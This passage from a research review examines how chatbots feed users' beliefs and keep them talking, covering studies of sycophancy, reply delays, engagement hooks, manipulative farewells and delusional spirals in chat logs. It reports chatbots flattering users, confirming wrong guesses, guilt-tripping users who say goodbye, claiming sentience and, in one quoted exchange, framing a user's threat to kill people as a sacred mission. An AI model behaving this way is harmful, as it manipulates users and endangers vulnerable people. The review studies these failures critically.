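Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument and also test it with people. In their analysis, a user shares a hypothesis and the chatbot responds with examples that fit it. The average belief across many users does not change, because the examples contain no new information about the world, but each user grows more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

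The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their best guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. They learn nothing from the example 8, 10, 12, because it fits that guess, but they can see from 2, 8, 14 that the guess is wrong.

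| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random examples of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A chatbot with no instructions about which examples to give had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, and most of them lost confidence in their first idea. The gap is large, though the comparison is less exact because more people in the random-examples group dropped out before giving a final rating.

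The experiment also shows that a chatbot can validate and mislead a user without praise, by offering only supporting examples in a neutral tone. Of the participants who used a fifth chatbot, which was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct but not told which examples to choose, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot. The default chatbot may not have been trying to please users, however. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have interpreted a stated guess as a request to check it.

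### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts between people, where being right matters more to a person's self-image than it does in a number puzzle. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

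They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Afterwards, all participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

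| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those whose chatbot had disapproved of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had approved. Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chat, they rated its competence 8 per cent higher and its integrity 9 per cent higher, and they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions, which could extend the loop beyond one conversation.

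Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that sycophantic replies affect users even when they recognise the sycophancy (Fortune, 2026). This is less encouraging than the Bayesian model, in which an informed user protects herself once the pattern is clear.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval with condemnation. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the measured difference may therefore come from condemnation making people reconsider, rather than approval making them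 more stubborn.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found weaker effects on judgement. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week study, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than those who talked to the neutral one. But a neutral chatbot may be a flawed baseline. Cheng and colleagues did not include one because people often took neutral replies as approval.

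### When a biased adviser still helps

The strongest evidence against a general spiral comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either straight away or after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

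The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was already leaning. Even so, users who leaned opposite ways moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that these users would end up further apart than people who had no chat. Users also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

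A second chatbot, instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward, brought the groups together less than the first did. Greater sycophancy therefore affected people's choices, but even this version did not drive them further apart than having no chat.

The Bayesian model helps explain the result. In the model, the chatbot reports one fact per round, so a sycophantic reply leaves out everything on the other side. But the chatbot in the experiment still devoted 38 per cent of its considerations to the opposing case, and some of these were probably new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users.

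These findings apply to short conversations about mostly impersonal choices. Someone deciding how much to invest has little reason to defend a first impression, and a four-minute conversation leaves little time for a belief to build up. The experiment is therefore evidence that ordinary sycophancy is unlikely to distort most everyday decisions, but it provides much less evidence about someone who discusses one cherished idea for weeks.

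### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have known for years that chatbots tend to agree with users, but the problem persists. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with its default behaviour and with three sets of added instructions. On questions of opinion, the default version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so 50 per cent of the time.

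They also asked the model factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The default version ended with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 81.9 per cent with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and fell to 8.7 per cent with instructions to put agreement first. All versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test without social pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to the user without changing its general knowledge.

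Agreement is less common in some real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in conversations about spirituality. Few facts in those subjects could contradict the user, so a false belief can go unchallenged for a long time. The figures are not comparable with the test scores above because they come from the company's automatic classifier, which looked for signs such as excessive praise and backing down when challenged.

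Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like the amount of agreement they already get, so companies have little reason to increase or reduce it.

### Comforting a user without endorsing a belief

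There is also a case for validation, which starts from the difference between a feeling and a claim. A chatbot can acknowledge the office worker's worry by saying that her manager's message was an unpleasant one to get on a Sunday night, which is reasonable whether or not her job is at risk. But if it tells her that she is probably about to be dismissed, it endorses a guess it cannot check.

People value affirming replies. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot, those who talked to an affirming one felt more cared for than those who talked to a neutral one, by about half a standard deviation, and more recognised for their strengths, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In principle, a chatbot can be warm without taking the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone had no effect on whether people felt in the right or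 wanted to make amends, while whether the chatbot sided with them had a large effect. But it is difficult to train a model to be warmer without also making it more agreeable, since the models that the University of Oxford team retrained to sound warmer also agreed more often with false beliefs.

A second argument is that blunt contradiction can harden a belief. A person who feels attacked may think up new reasons for their view, or leave and find a more agreeable listener. In a partial test of this, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of several versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including a default version and one that put accuracy first. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the default. But their views did not harden. They came away less confident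 in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the default version, and moved towards a more extreme opinion less often.

Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no evidence that flattery makes critical information easier to accept. Neither experiment tested harsh contradiction or deeply held beliefs, so users could still harden their views in those cases. The more immediate risk is that users leave. Participants in a paid experiment have a reason to finish a conversation that annoys them, while an ordinary user can close the window or open a more agreeable chatbot.

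Comfort alone may not be enough, because people often take a neutral reply as approval. A chatbot that only sympathises with the office worker may leave her thinking that it shares her fear. To avoid that, it also has to tell her plainly that nothing in the message shows her job is at risk.

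## Pacing: delays, silences and replies that prolong the conversation

A delay can change how a reply comes across even if the words stay the same. The length of the conversation also matters because a loop's gain applies again with each exchange, so keeping someone talking can do harm or good depending on the gain. Suppose the office worker is ready to close her laptop, but a question at the end of the chatbot's reply keeps her typing for three more exchanges. With a gain of 1.2, her alarm ends up 73 per cent higher than when she wanted to stop, whereas with a gain of 0.8 it falls by about half.

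A user experiences the wait for a reply, but a model works only from the text in its context, which is normally the same whether the user answered at once or after ten minutes. The user's silence can influence the next reply only if the software adds a timestamp or runs a timer.

### Fast replies seem less thoughtful

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied the delay before a chatbot's replies. The 240 participants, all in the United States, used GPT-4o for either three writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or three advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a job offer. Each participant waited the same 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to start, and the software then displayed the text at a fixed speed. A pulsing cursor was the only sign that a reply was coming.

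Waiting ten times as long hardly changed what people did. They sent an average of 6.2 messages in the writing tasks and 5.1 in the advice tasks. The delay did not reliably change these numbers or how often people copied text, edited a message or opened a new chat. Earlier research on computer systems had suggested that slow responses lead people to send fewer, more deliberate commands. Twelve participants described something similar, such as packing more into each message to avoid another wait, but they were too few to shift the averages.

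The delay did change how people rated the replies. On a seven-point scale, those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated the replies about a quarter of a point less useful than the 9-second group did. The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. Trust in the information was about the same at every delay.

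People often judge quality by apparent effort, and a delay can look like effort. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing, while 45 per cent said it made little or no difference to them. The added time had no effect on the replies. It also did little to make people reflect, as only five participants, all in the 9-second group, said they had used it to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

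Tan and colleagues designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small change in behaviour. None of the participants were upset or in a hurry. The researchers counted messages and clicks but did not analyse whether a wait changed the tone or content of what people wrote next, which is where a feedback loop would appear.

### Pauses that fit what the user has said

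In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to build a chatbot that, like a good listener, pauses after a painful confession and answers a practical question straight away. They first studied ten videos of counselling sessions, some possibly staged, and sorted 289 moments into eight strategies according to what the client had just said and how long the counsellor waited. In 29 per cent of the moments, the client wanted information and the counsellor gave it without a deliberate pause. The longest silences, of up to 16 seconds, followed expressions of intense pain and accounted for only 2 per cent of the moments.

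The chatbot applies these strategies in two steps. If a user writes that she can't stop crying and that everything feels overwhelming, GPT-4o first classifies the message as intense distress and chooses a strategy called "holding", with a pause of about eight seconds. It then follows a second set of instructions to write a reply for that strategy. The user sees an invitation to breathe slowly, then a silence during which a status line shows that the assistant is "in holding space", then a gentle question about what she is noticing. A question about which skills a project manager needs gets a reply with no added pause. When a user writes that her job is fine, just a bit tiring sometimes, the chatbot waits nearly three seconds and asks, "A bit tiring sometimes?"

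Fifty people each had two conversations of at least ten minutes, one playing a burnt-out employee and one playing someone whose partner had grown distant. Half of them used the paced chatbot and half used a version that replied as soon as it could. In both roles, people found the paced chatbot more human and its conversations smoother. In the conversation about work, they also rated it a better listener (5.74 against 5.05 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more as a caring presence (5.45 against 4.73). Neither of these two differences was statistically reliable in the conversation about a partner.

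The paced chatbot's users also used more emotional words, referred to themselves more often and had many more exchanges. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the pauses, but the chatbot's wording had changed too. The ordinary version's instructions simply asked it to be supportive and reflective, while the paced version's often called for a very short reply that left the user to continue. Of the paced version's 426 replies, 103 followed a strategy of repeating the user's phrase as a question, and 41 followed a strategy of offering an unfinished phrase, such as "And because…", for the user to complete. It also sent a message after a minute of inactivity saying it was still there.

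A third of the paced chatbot's replies were therefore little more than requests for another message, which could have lengthened the conversations even without the pauses. The researchers counted the total number of emotional words and pronouns, so longer conversations would have raised those figures too. The average message was only slightly longer, at 19.9 words against 18.2, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Jiang and colleagues checked that the two versions' replies covered similar subject matter, but this check might not distinguish a long answer from a short question. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot built to listen gets people to say more, but much weaker evidence that the pauses are responsible.

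Some participants disliked waiting. One felt irritated and wondered if the system was malfunctioning, and another forgot what she had meant to write next. All the participants came from East Asian cultural backgrounds, and the researchers point out that silence can signal respect or careful thought in those cultures. People who associate silence with indifference might react less favourably.

### Why silence does more harm in speech

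An experiment with spoken conversation gave the opposite result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model wrote the characters' lines, and each character took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to respond. When nothing filled the gap, people felt less absorbed after waiting 6.5 seconds than after waiting 1.5. They also thought the character less competent, felt more awkward and were less willing to talk to it again. Afterwards, 31 of the 54 named one of the fastest characters as their favourite, and 33 named one of the slowest as their least favourite.

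| Experiment | Setting | Delays | Effect on ratings | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Typed writing and advice tasks | 2, 9 or 20 seconds, fixed for each person | Replies seemed more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 | None found |
| Jiang and colleagues | Typed talk about personal problems | None to 16 seconds, chosen to suit the message | Chatbot seemed more human and conversation smoother | More exchanges and emotional words, but the replies' wording also differed |
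| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken errands in virtual reality | 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, fixed for each character | Characters seemed less absorbing and competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5 | Not tested |

The difference between speech and typing may explain much of the conflict. In human conversation, according to research that Maslych and colleagues summarise, the average gap between speakers is less than a second, and people sometimes start answering before the other person has finished. Responses begin to feel unnatural after about two seconds, and a silence of more than four can suggest that communication has broken down. Listeners may take a gap of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a no. Typed conversation has a looser rhythm because people are used to waiting while someone writes. The nine-second delay that made GPT-4o seem thoughtful would be very uncomfortable in a spoken conversation at a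 hotel reception desk.

People also interpret a pause according to what they think it is for. An employee who has just confessed to burnout can easily imagine that the listener is considering it, but a customer returning a shirt has no reason to think that the shop assistant needs six seconds to reflect. Jiang and colleagues' chatbot avoided unexplained pauses of this kind by answering practical questions immediately, and it used a status line to explain its longer silences.

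The virtual-reality experiment partly tested this explanation, because some characters touched their chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see" during the delay. This visible reason for the wait made the 4-second and 6.5-second delays feel shorter, but did not reliably make the characters seem more absorbing or competent. A loading icon with a sound had no reliable effect on any rating. None of the three experiments tested the same pauses in both speech and text, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

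A pause can also raise users' expectations of the reply. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a slow algorithm more and followed its advice more often when the advice was accurate, but trusted it less when the advice was wrong. The delay affected people's behaviour as well as their trust, but the experiment used an algorithm that gave advice, not a conversational chatbot.

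If people take a wait as evidence of thought, an artificial delay can also mislead them. Tan and colleagues warn that it may lead users to overrate a chatbot's reasoning, and recommend telling users when a product delays replies deliberately. The concern applies especially to agreement. If a chatbot waits nine seconds before confirming the office worker's fear, she may think it has weighed the evidence. Trust ratings did not rise with the delay, which suggests the effect on belief may be small, but the participants had no personal stake in the answers.

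### A useful next step or a hook

A chatbot can affect the length of a conversation more directly through the way it ends its replies. It can ask a question, offer to do something else or hint at information it has not yet given. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* quotes the researcher Michal Luria, who compares the follow-up action after each prompt to infinite scroll, the feature that makes social media feeds endless. The article also quotes OpenAI's 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A few extra exchanges can therefore make a conversation long enough for the safeguards to become less reliable.

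*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) identifies 37 dark patterns (deceptive or manipulative designs that may undermine a user's autonomy or well-being). The researchers wrote it for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights. They started from patterns already described in websites, games and apps, and worked out which could apply to chatbots. One group of patterns encourages people to use a chatbot for longer than they intended, for example by prolonging conversations, adding game-like rewards or behaving unpredictably. The study's examples illustrate what can happen but do not show how often it does.

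A chatbot's closing question may come from its training without anyone having decided to include it, as Joshi and colleagues point out. User ratings, for example, could encourage closing offers just as they encourage agreement. This differs from a misleading button on a website, which somebody usually has to design. The user's experience is the same whether or not the company intended the chatbot to prolong the conversation.

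A question can prolong a conversation without being manipulative. In the calmer version of the Sunday evening, the chatbot's question about what was due that week added an exchange, but the user had good reason to answer. The chatbot lacked that information, and asking for it led to a practical suggestion. The alarming version could have ended with a teaser, such as "There's one sign of an upcoming dismissal that most people miss. Want to know what it is?" The chatbot would then have been withholding information it could have given, and the user would have had to send another message to get the rest of the answer.

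Offers are harder to classify. An offer to draft a reply to the manager is useful if the office worker wants to send one that night. If the chatbot adds an offer to every answer, whether or not she wants one, the offers mainly give her a reason to continue. Even the message that Jiang and colleagues' chatbot sent after a minute of silence could reassure one user and draw another back into a conversation they had finished.

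### Testing models for hooks

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models use engagement hooks, which they define as tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". Examples include cliffhangers, reminders that the chatbot is always available, and more warmth than the request called for. They prohibit these hooks in a design code for chatbots, which they drew up with advice from psychologists and from people who work on user safety at AI companies. Their test also covers eight other rules, on behaviour such as flattery and claims to have human experiences.

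The test consists of 969 opening messages. About a third come directly from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers used language models to adapt the rest from similar conversations. Each model writes one reply to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the reply breaks particular rules. A message counts towards the score for a rule only if an older model broke that rule when answering it. The results therefore show how models respond to messages that are likely to lead to violations, and overstate how common hooks are in everyday use.

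Claude Opus 4.6 itself used a hook in 36.3 per cent of the cases that tested for one. Letting it reason at length before replying lowered the rate only slightly, to 34.1 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of the 26 models, and the highest rate was more than 50 percentage points above it. Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of violations, at 13.8 per cent, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 67.3 per cent. The two were released 19 months apart, so these habits can change quickly between versions of a chatbot.

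The scores for hooks are less precise than these percentages suggest. When Huang and colleagues rephrased a few of the messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule. Either the models' closing lines vary a great deal with the user's wording, or many replies are borderline cases between a hook and a helpful offer.

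The choice of judge also affects which replies are classed as hooks. When pairs of people assessed 20 replies for hooks, they agreed on 19. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human verdicts 82.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 only 57.5 per cent. People may therefore recognise hooks fairly consistently even though the judgement is hard to automate, but 20 replies are too few to be sure.

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable but a later one had not. Grok 4.7 again did best, breaking 20.1 per cent of the rules tested. Its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that its behaviour deteriorated during the conversation, because the researchers counted a rule as broken if any of several replies broke it. The users' messages also came from the original ChatGPT conversations, so the users were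 not responding to the new model's hooks. The test therefore measures what the chatbot contributes to a loop, but not whether the hooks keep anyone talking.

### Replies that resist a goodbye

A hook's effect is easier to study after a goodbye, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. More than a third of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics. These were telling users they were leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, suggesting that the chatbot would suffer without them, pressing them to answer a question, ignoring the goodbye and, in role-play, describing physically holding them back.

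The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary or a manipulative farewell. Manipulative farewells increased participants' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people have little reason to write more after an ordinary farewell, so a few extra messages make a big relative difference. Still, because the researchers varied the farewell experimentally, this is much stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than the experiments on delays provide.

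People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. They were curious when the chatbot hinted at something interesting and angry when it tried to stop them from leaving. An angry user who writes back to insist on going gives the chatbot another chance to reply. The tactics also had a downside for the companies, because they made people more inclined to give up the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

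Button labels can also pressure users to stay. 404 Media describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies make it easy to end a conversation, and that chatbots by default should not respond to a goodbye by guilt-tripping the user or simulating distress.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The farewell experiments support discounting time spent, since that measure would count minutes of irritated argument as success. But OpenAI added that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. People may also want to return to a chatbot because it takes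 their side, as Cheng and colleagues found.

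## Topic escalation: how conversations move to higher stakes

The longer a conversation lasts, the further its subject can move from where it began. The stakes are especially likely to rise when the chatbot restates what the user wrote, extends it beyond that, and gives the extended version greater significance. The user then answers the extended version, which becomes the starting point for the next reply.

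Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot why the blackbirds in his garden have gone quiet before rain several times this month. The chatbot replies that he has noticed birds responding to the weather before he can feel it, that his garden may be working as an early-warning system, and that scientists have hardly explored the idea. He then asks how to build a warning system. The chatbot suggests keeping a log and buying some cheap microphones, and adds that a few hundred gardens like his could change how the country forecasts storms. The teacher asks who he would talk to at the Met Office, although his evidence is still only a handful of afternoons in one garden.

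Most of this could pass for ordinary encouragement, since restating a person's point is good listening and keeping a log is sensible advice. The problem is that the chatbot also extended his point. Asking whether the birds also go quiet on dry days would have paid just as much attention to his observation and kept the conversation on blackbirds.

A topic has no usual level to drift back to, as a person's mood tends to. Once the teacher and the chatbot are discussing a forecasting network, the network stays in the context, and one of them would have to make a deliberate effort to return to the birds. The stakes can therefore keep rising even if the chatbot exaggerates by the same modest amount each time, because each extension builds on the last.

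### Nineteen harmful chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had already written about several of them. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One person's history contains almost a third of the messages.

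Several of these histories began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and later started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters as one of the screenplay's characters. A third was discussing physics when a faulty explanation from the chatbot led them to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and they decided to notify space agencies. Pseudoscientific theories and the idea that AI is sentient each appeared in about half of the histories. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

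The researchers often saw replies like those in the blackbird example. The chatbot would rephrase what the user had said and extrapolate from it, then tell them that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. When one user said that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence against its being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

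To count such behaviour, the team defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. Labelling every message by hand was not feasible, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored how well it fitted a code from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

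The team then checked the model's labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans. The model missed few matches, but people confirmed only 183 of the 299 messages it flagged.

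The table gives the main rates as shares of the chatbot's or the user's messages, averaged across participants. The last column shows how many of the flagged test messages the human judges confirmed.

| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Flagged test messages confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
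| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance look fairly reliable, but those for restating and grand significance, which matter most for topic escalation, do not. If people would confirm only 4 in 13 of all the messages flagged for grand significance, the true rate would be about 12 per cent instead of 37.5. Thirteen messages are too few to establish the rate, and the human judges barely agreed with one another about this code (kappa 0.167). None of the 28 codes covers extending a user's point, so the study did not count how often a single reply restated, extended and elevated one. The evidence for that pattern is the researchers' own reading of the logs.

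The preprint also gives two figures for sycophancy as a whole, over 80 per cent of chatbot messages in its introduction and over 70 per cent in its results. The team's summary of the version published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, gives over 70 per cent. That version lists the authors in a different order, as Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026). Sycophancy is a broad category here, since it includes plain praise and restatement.

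### Romance, claims of sentience and longer conversations

In some of the histories, the conversations became more intimate as the ideas escalated. Fifteen of the 19 participants sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot, and in all but one of the histories the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

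These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. Based on the paper's counts, about 31 per cent of three-message stretches would contain a romantic statement from the chatbot if such statements were spread at random. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that share to about 77 per cent.

A loop could produce this pattern. A user declares love, the chatbot returns it and describes feelings of its own, and the user then has more reason to believe the love is mutual. But romantic statements cluster in particular people's conversations. In an established romance, the chatbot may declare love in most stretches, whatever the user has just written. The comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of any single message. A fairer comparison would use other moments in the same romance. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly how influence builds up and decays in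 logs of this kind.

Conversations also lasted longer after romantic messages. For each code, the researchers fitted a regression to every message by the relevant party:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The ratio of the remaining conversation length after messages with the code to that after messages without it is e^β₁. This ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. The remaining conversation was also longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or said the user's ideas had grand significance.

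This result mostly means that romantic messages occur in longer conversations. It does not show that romance prolonged them. Once the regression adjusts for the fraction of the conversation completed, the number of messages remaining depends almost entirely on the conversation's total length. For example, a message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Romance may keep people talking, or a long conversation may give romance time to develop, and Moore and colleagues accept both possibilities.

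### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence against others. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages. The percentages overlap because a chatbot could respond in more than one way.

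| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The preprint gives two values for the last of these figures, the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence. It is 17 per cent in one passage but a third in the introduction and a chart. The summary of the published version gives 33.3 per cent. The 17 per cent may be a slip, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases.

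Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model's labels for the replies. In the test sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages the model had flagged as encouraging violence and 3 of the 10 it had flagged as discouraging it. The labels may be more accurate for replies to an explicit threat, where the meaning is clearer. A few people could also strongly affect the percentages, because only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones.

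A chatbot can escalate a user's threat. In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate". The reply treated his false belief as true, added the idea that she could be resurrected, and presented his threat as a kind of sacred mission.

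### What the sample cannot show

Everyone in the study reported harm, and the researchers excluded histories that showed no sign of delusion. All 19 therefore include delusions because of how they were selected, and the study cannot show how often conversations go this way. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation because it draws on interviews with nine people who report such spirals.

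The study also has no comparison group, such as people who used GPT-4o just as heavily over the same months and came to no harm. If the chatbot had told those people just as often that their ideas had grand significance, the behaviour would be general to GPT-4o, and the explanation for the harm would have to include something else, such as isolation, lost sleep or an existing illness. If it had done so much less often, the behaviour would look more like a cause. The 37.5 per cent figure is consistent with both possibilities. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from harmless ones.

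Some of the findings hold without a comparison group. A reply that encourages a user to kill someone is a failure no matter how the chatbot treats other users. The histories also show that a conversation can move from a screenplay to a romance, or from a physics question to a report for space agencies, with the chatbot contributing at each stage.

### Newer models in the same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether newer models would have replied differently. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' chat histories. They gave each model a stretch up to one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged the reply. They repeated this for the next user message, always keeping the original chatbot's earlier replies in the context.

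In the original conversations, the rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, was 86.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 per cent. But the researchers had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so almost any new replies would have looked better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50.3 per cent when they reran it. The fall from 50.3 to 15.6 per cent is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress. Other companies' models varied widely, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70 per cent.

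Longer contexts made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had contained the same behaviour. A model that enters a conversation already at high stakes is thus more likely to keep the stakes high. The test does not show whether the newer models would have raised the stakes themselves, because the users were answering the original chatbot.

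### Where conversations drift without a person

Researchers can study a chatbot's contribution to this drift by having two models talk to each other. These conversations often end in a characteristic state, which researchers call an attractor. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a state that a changing system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl.

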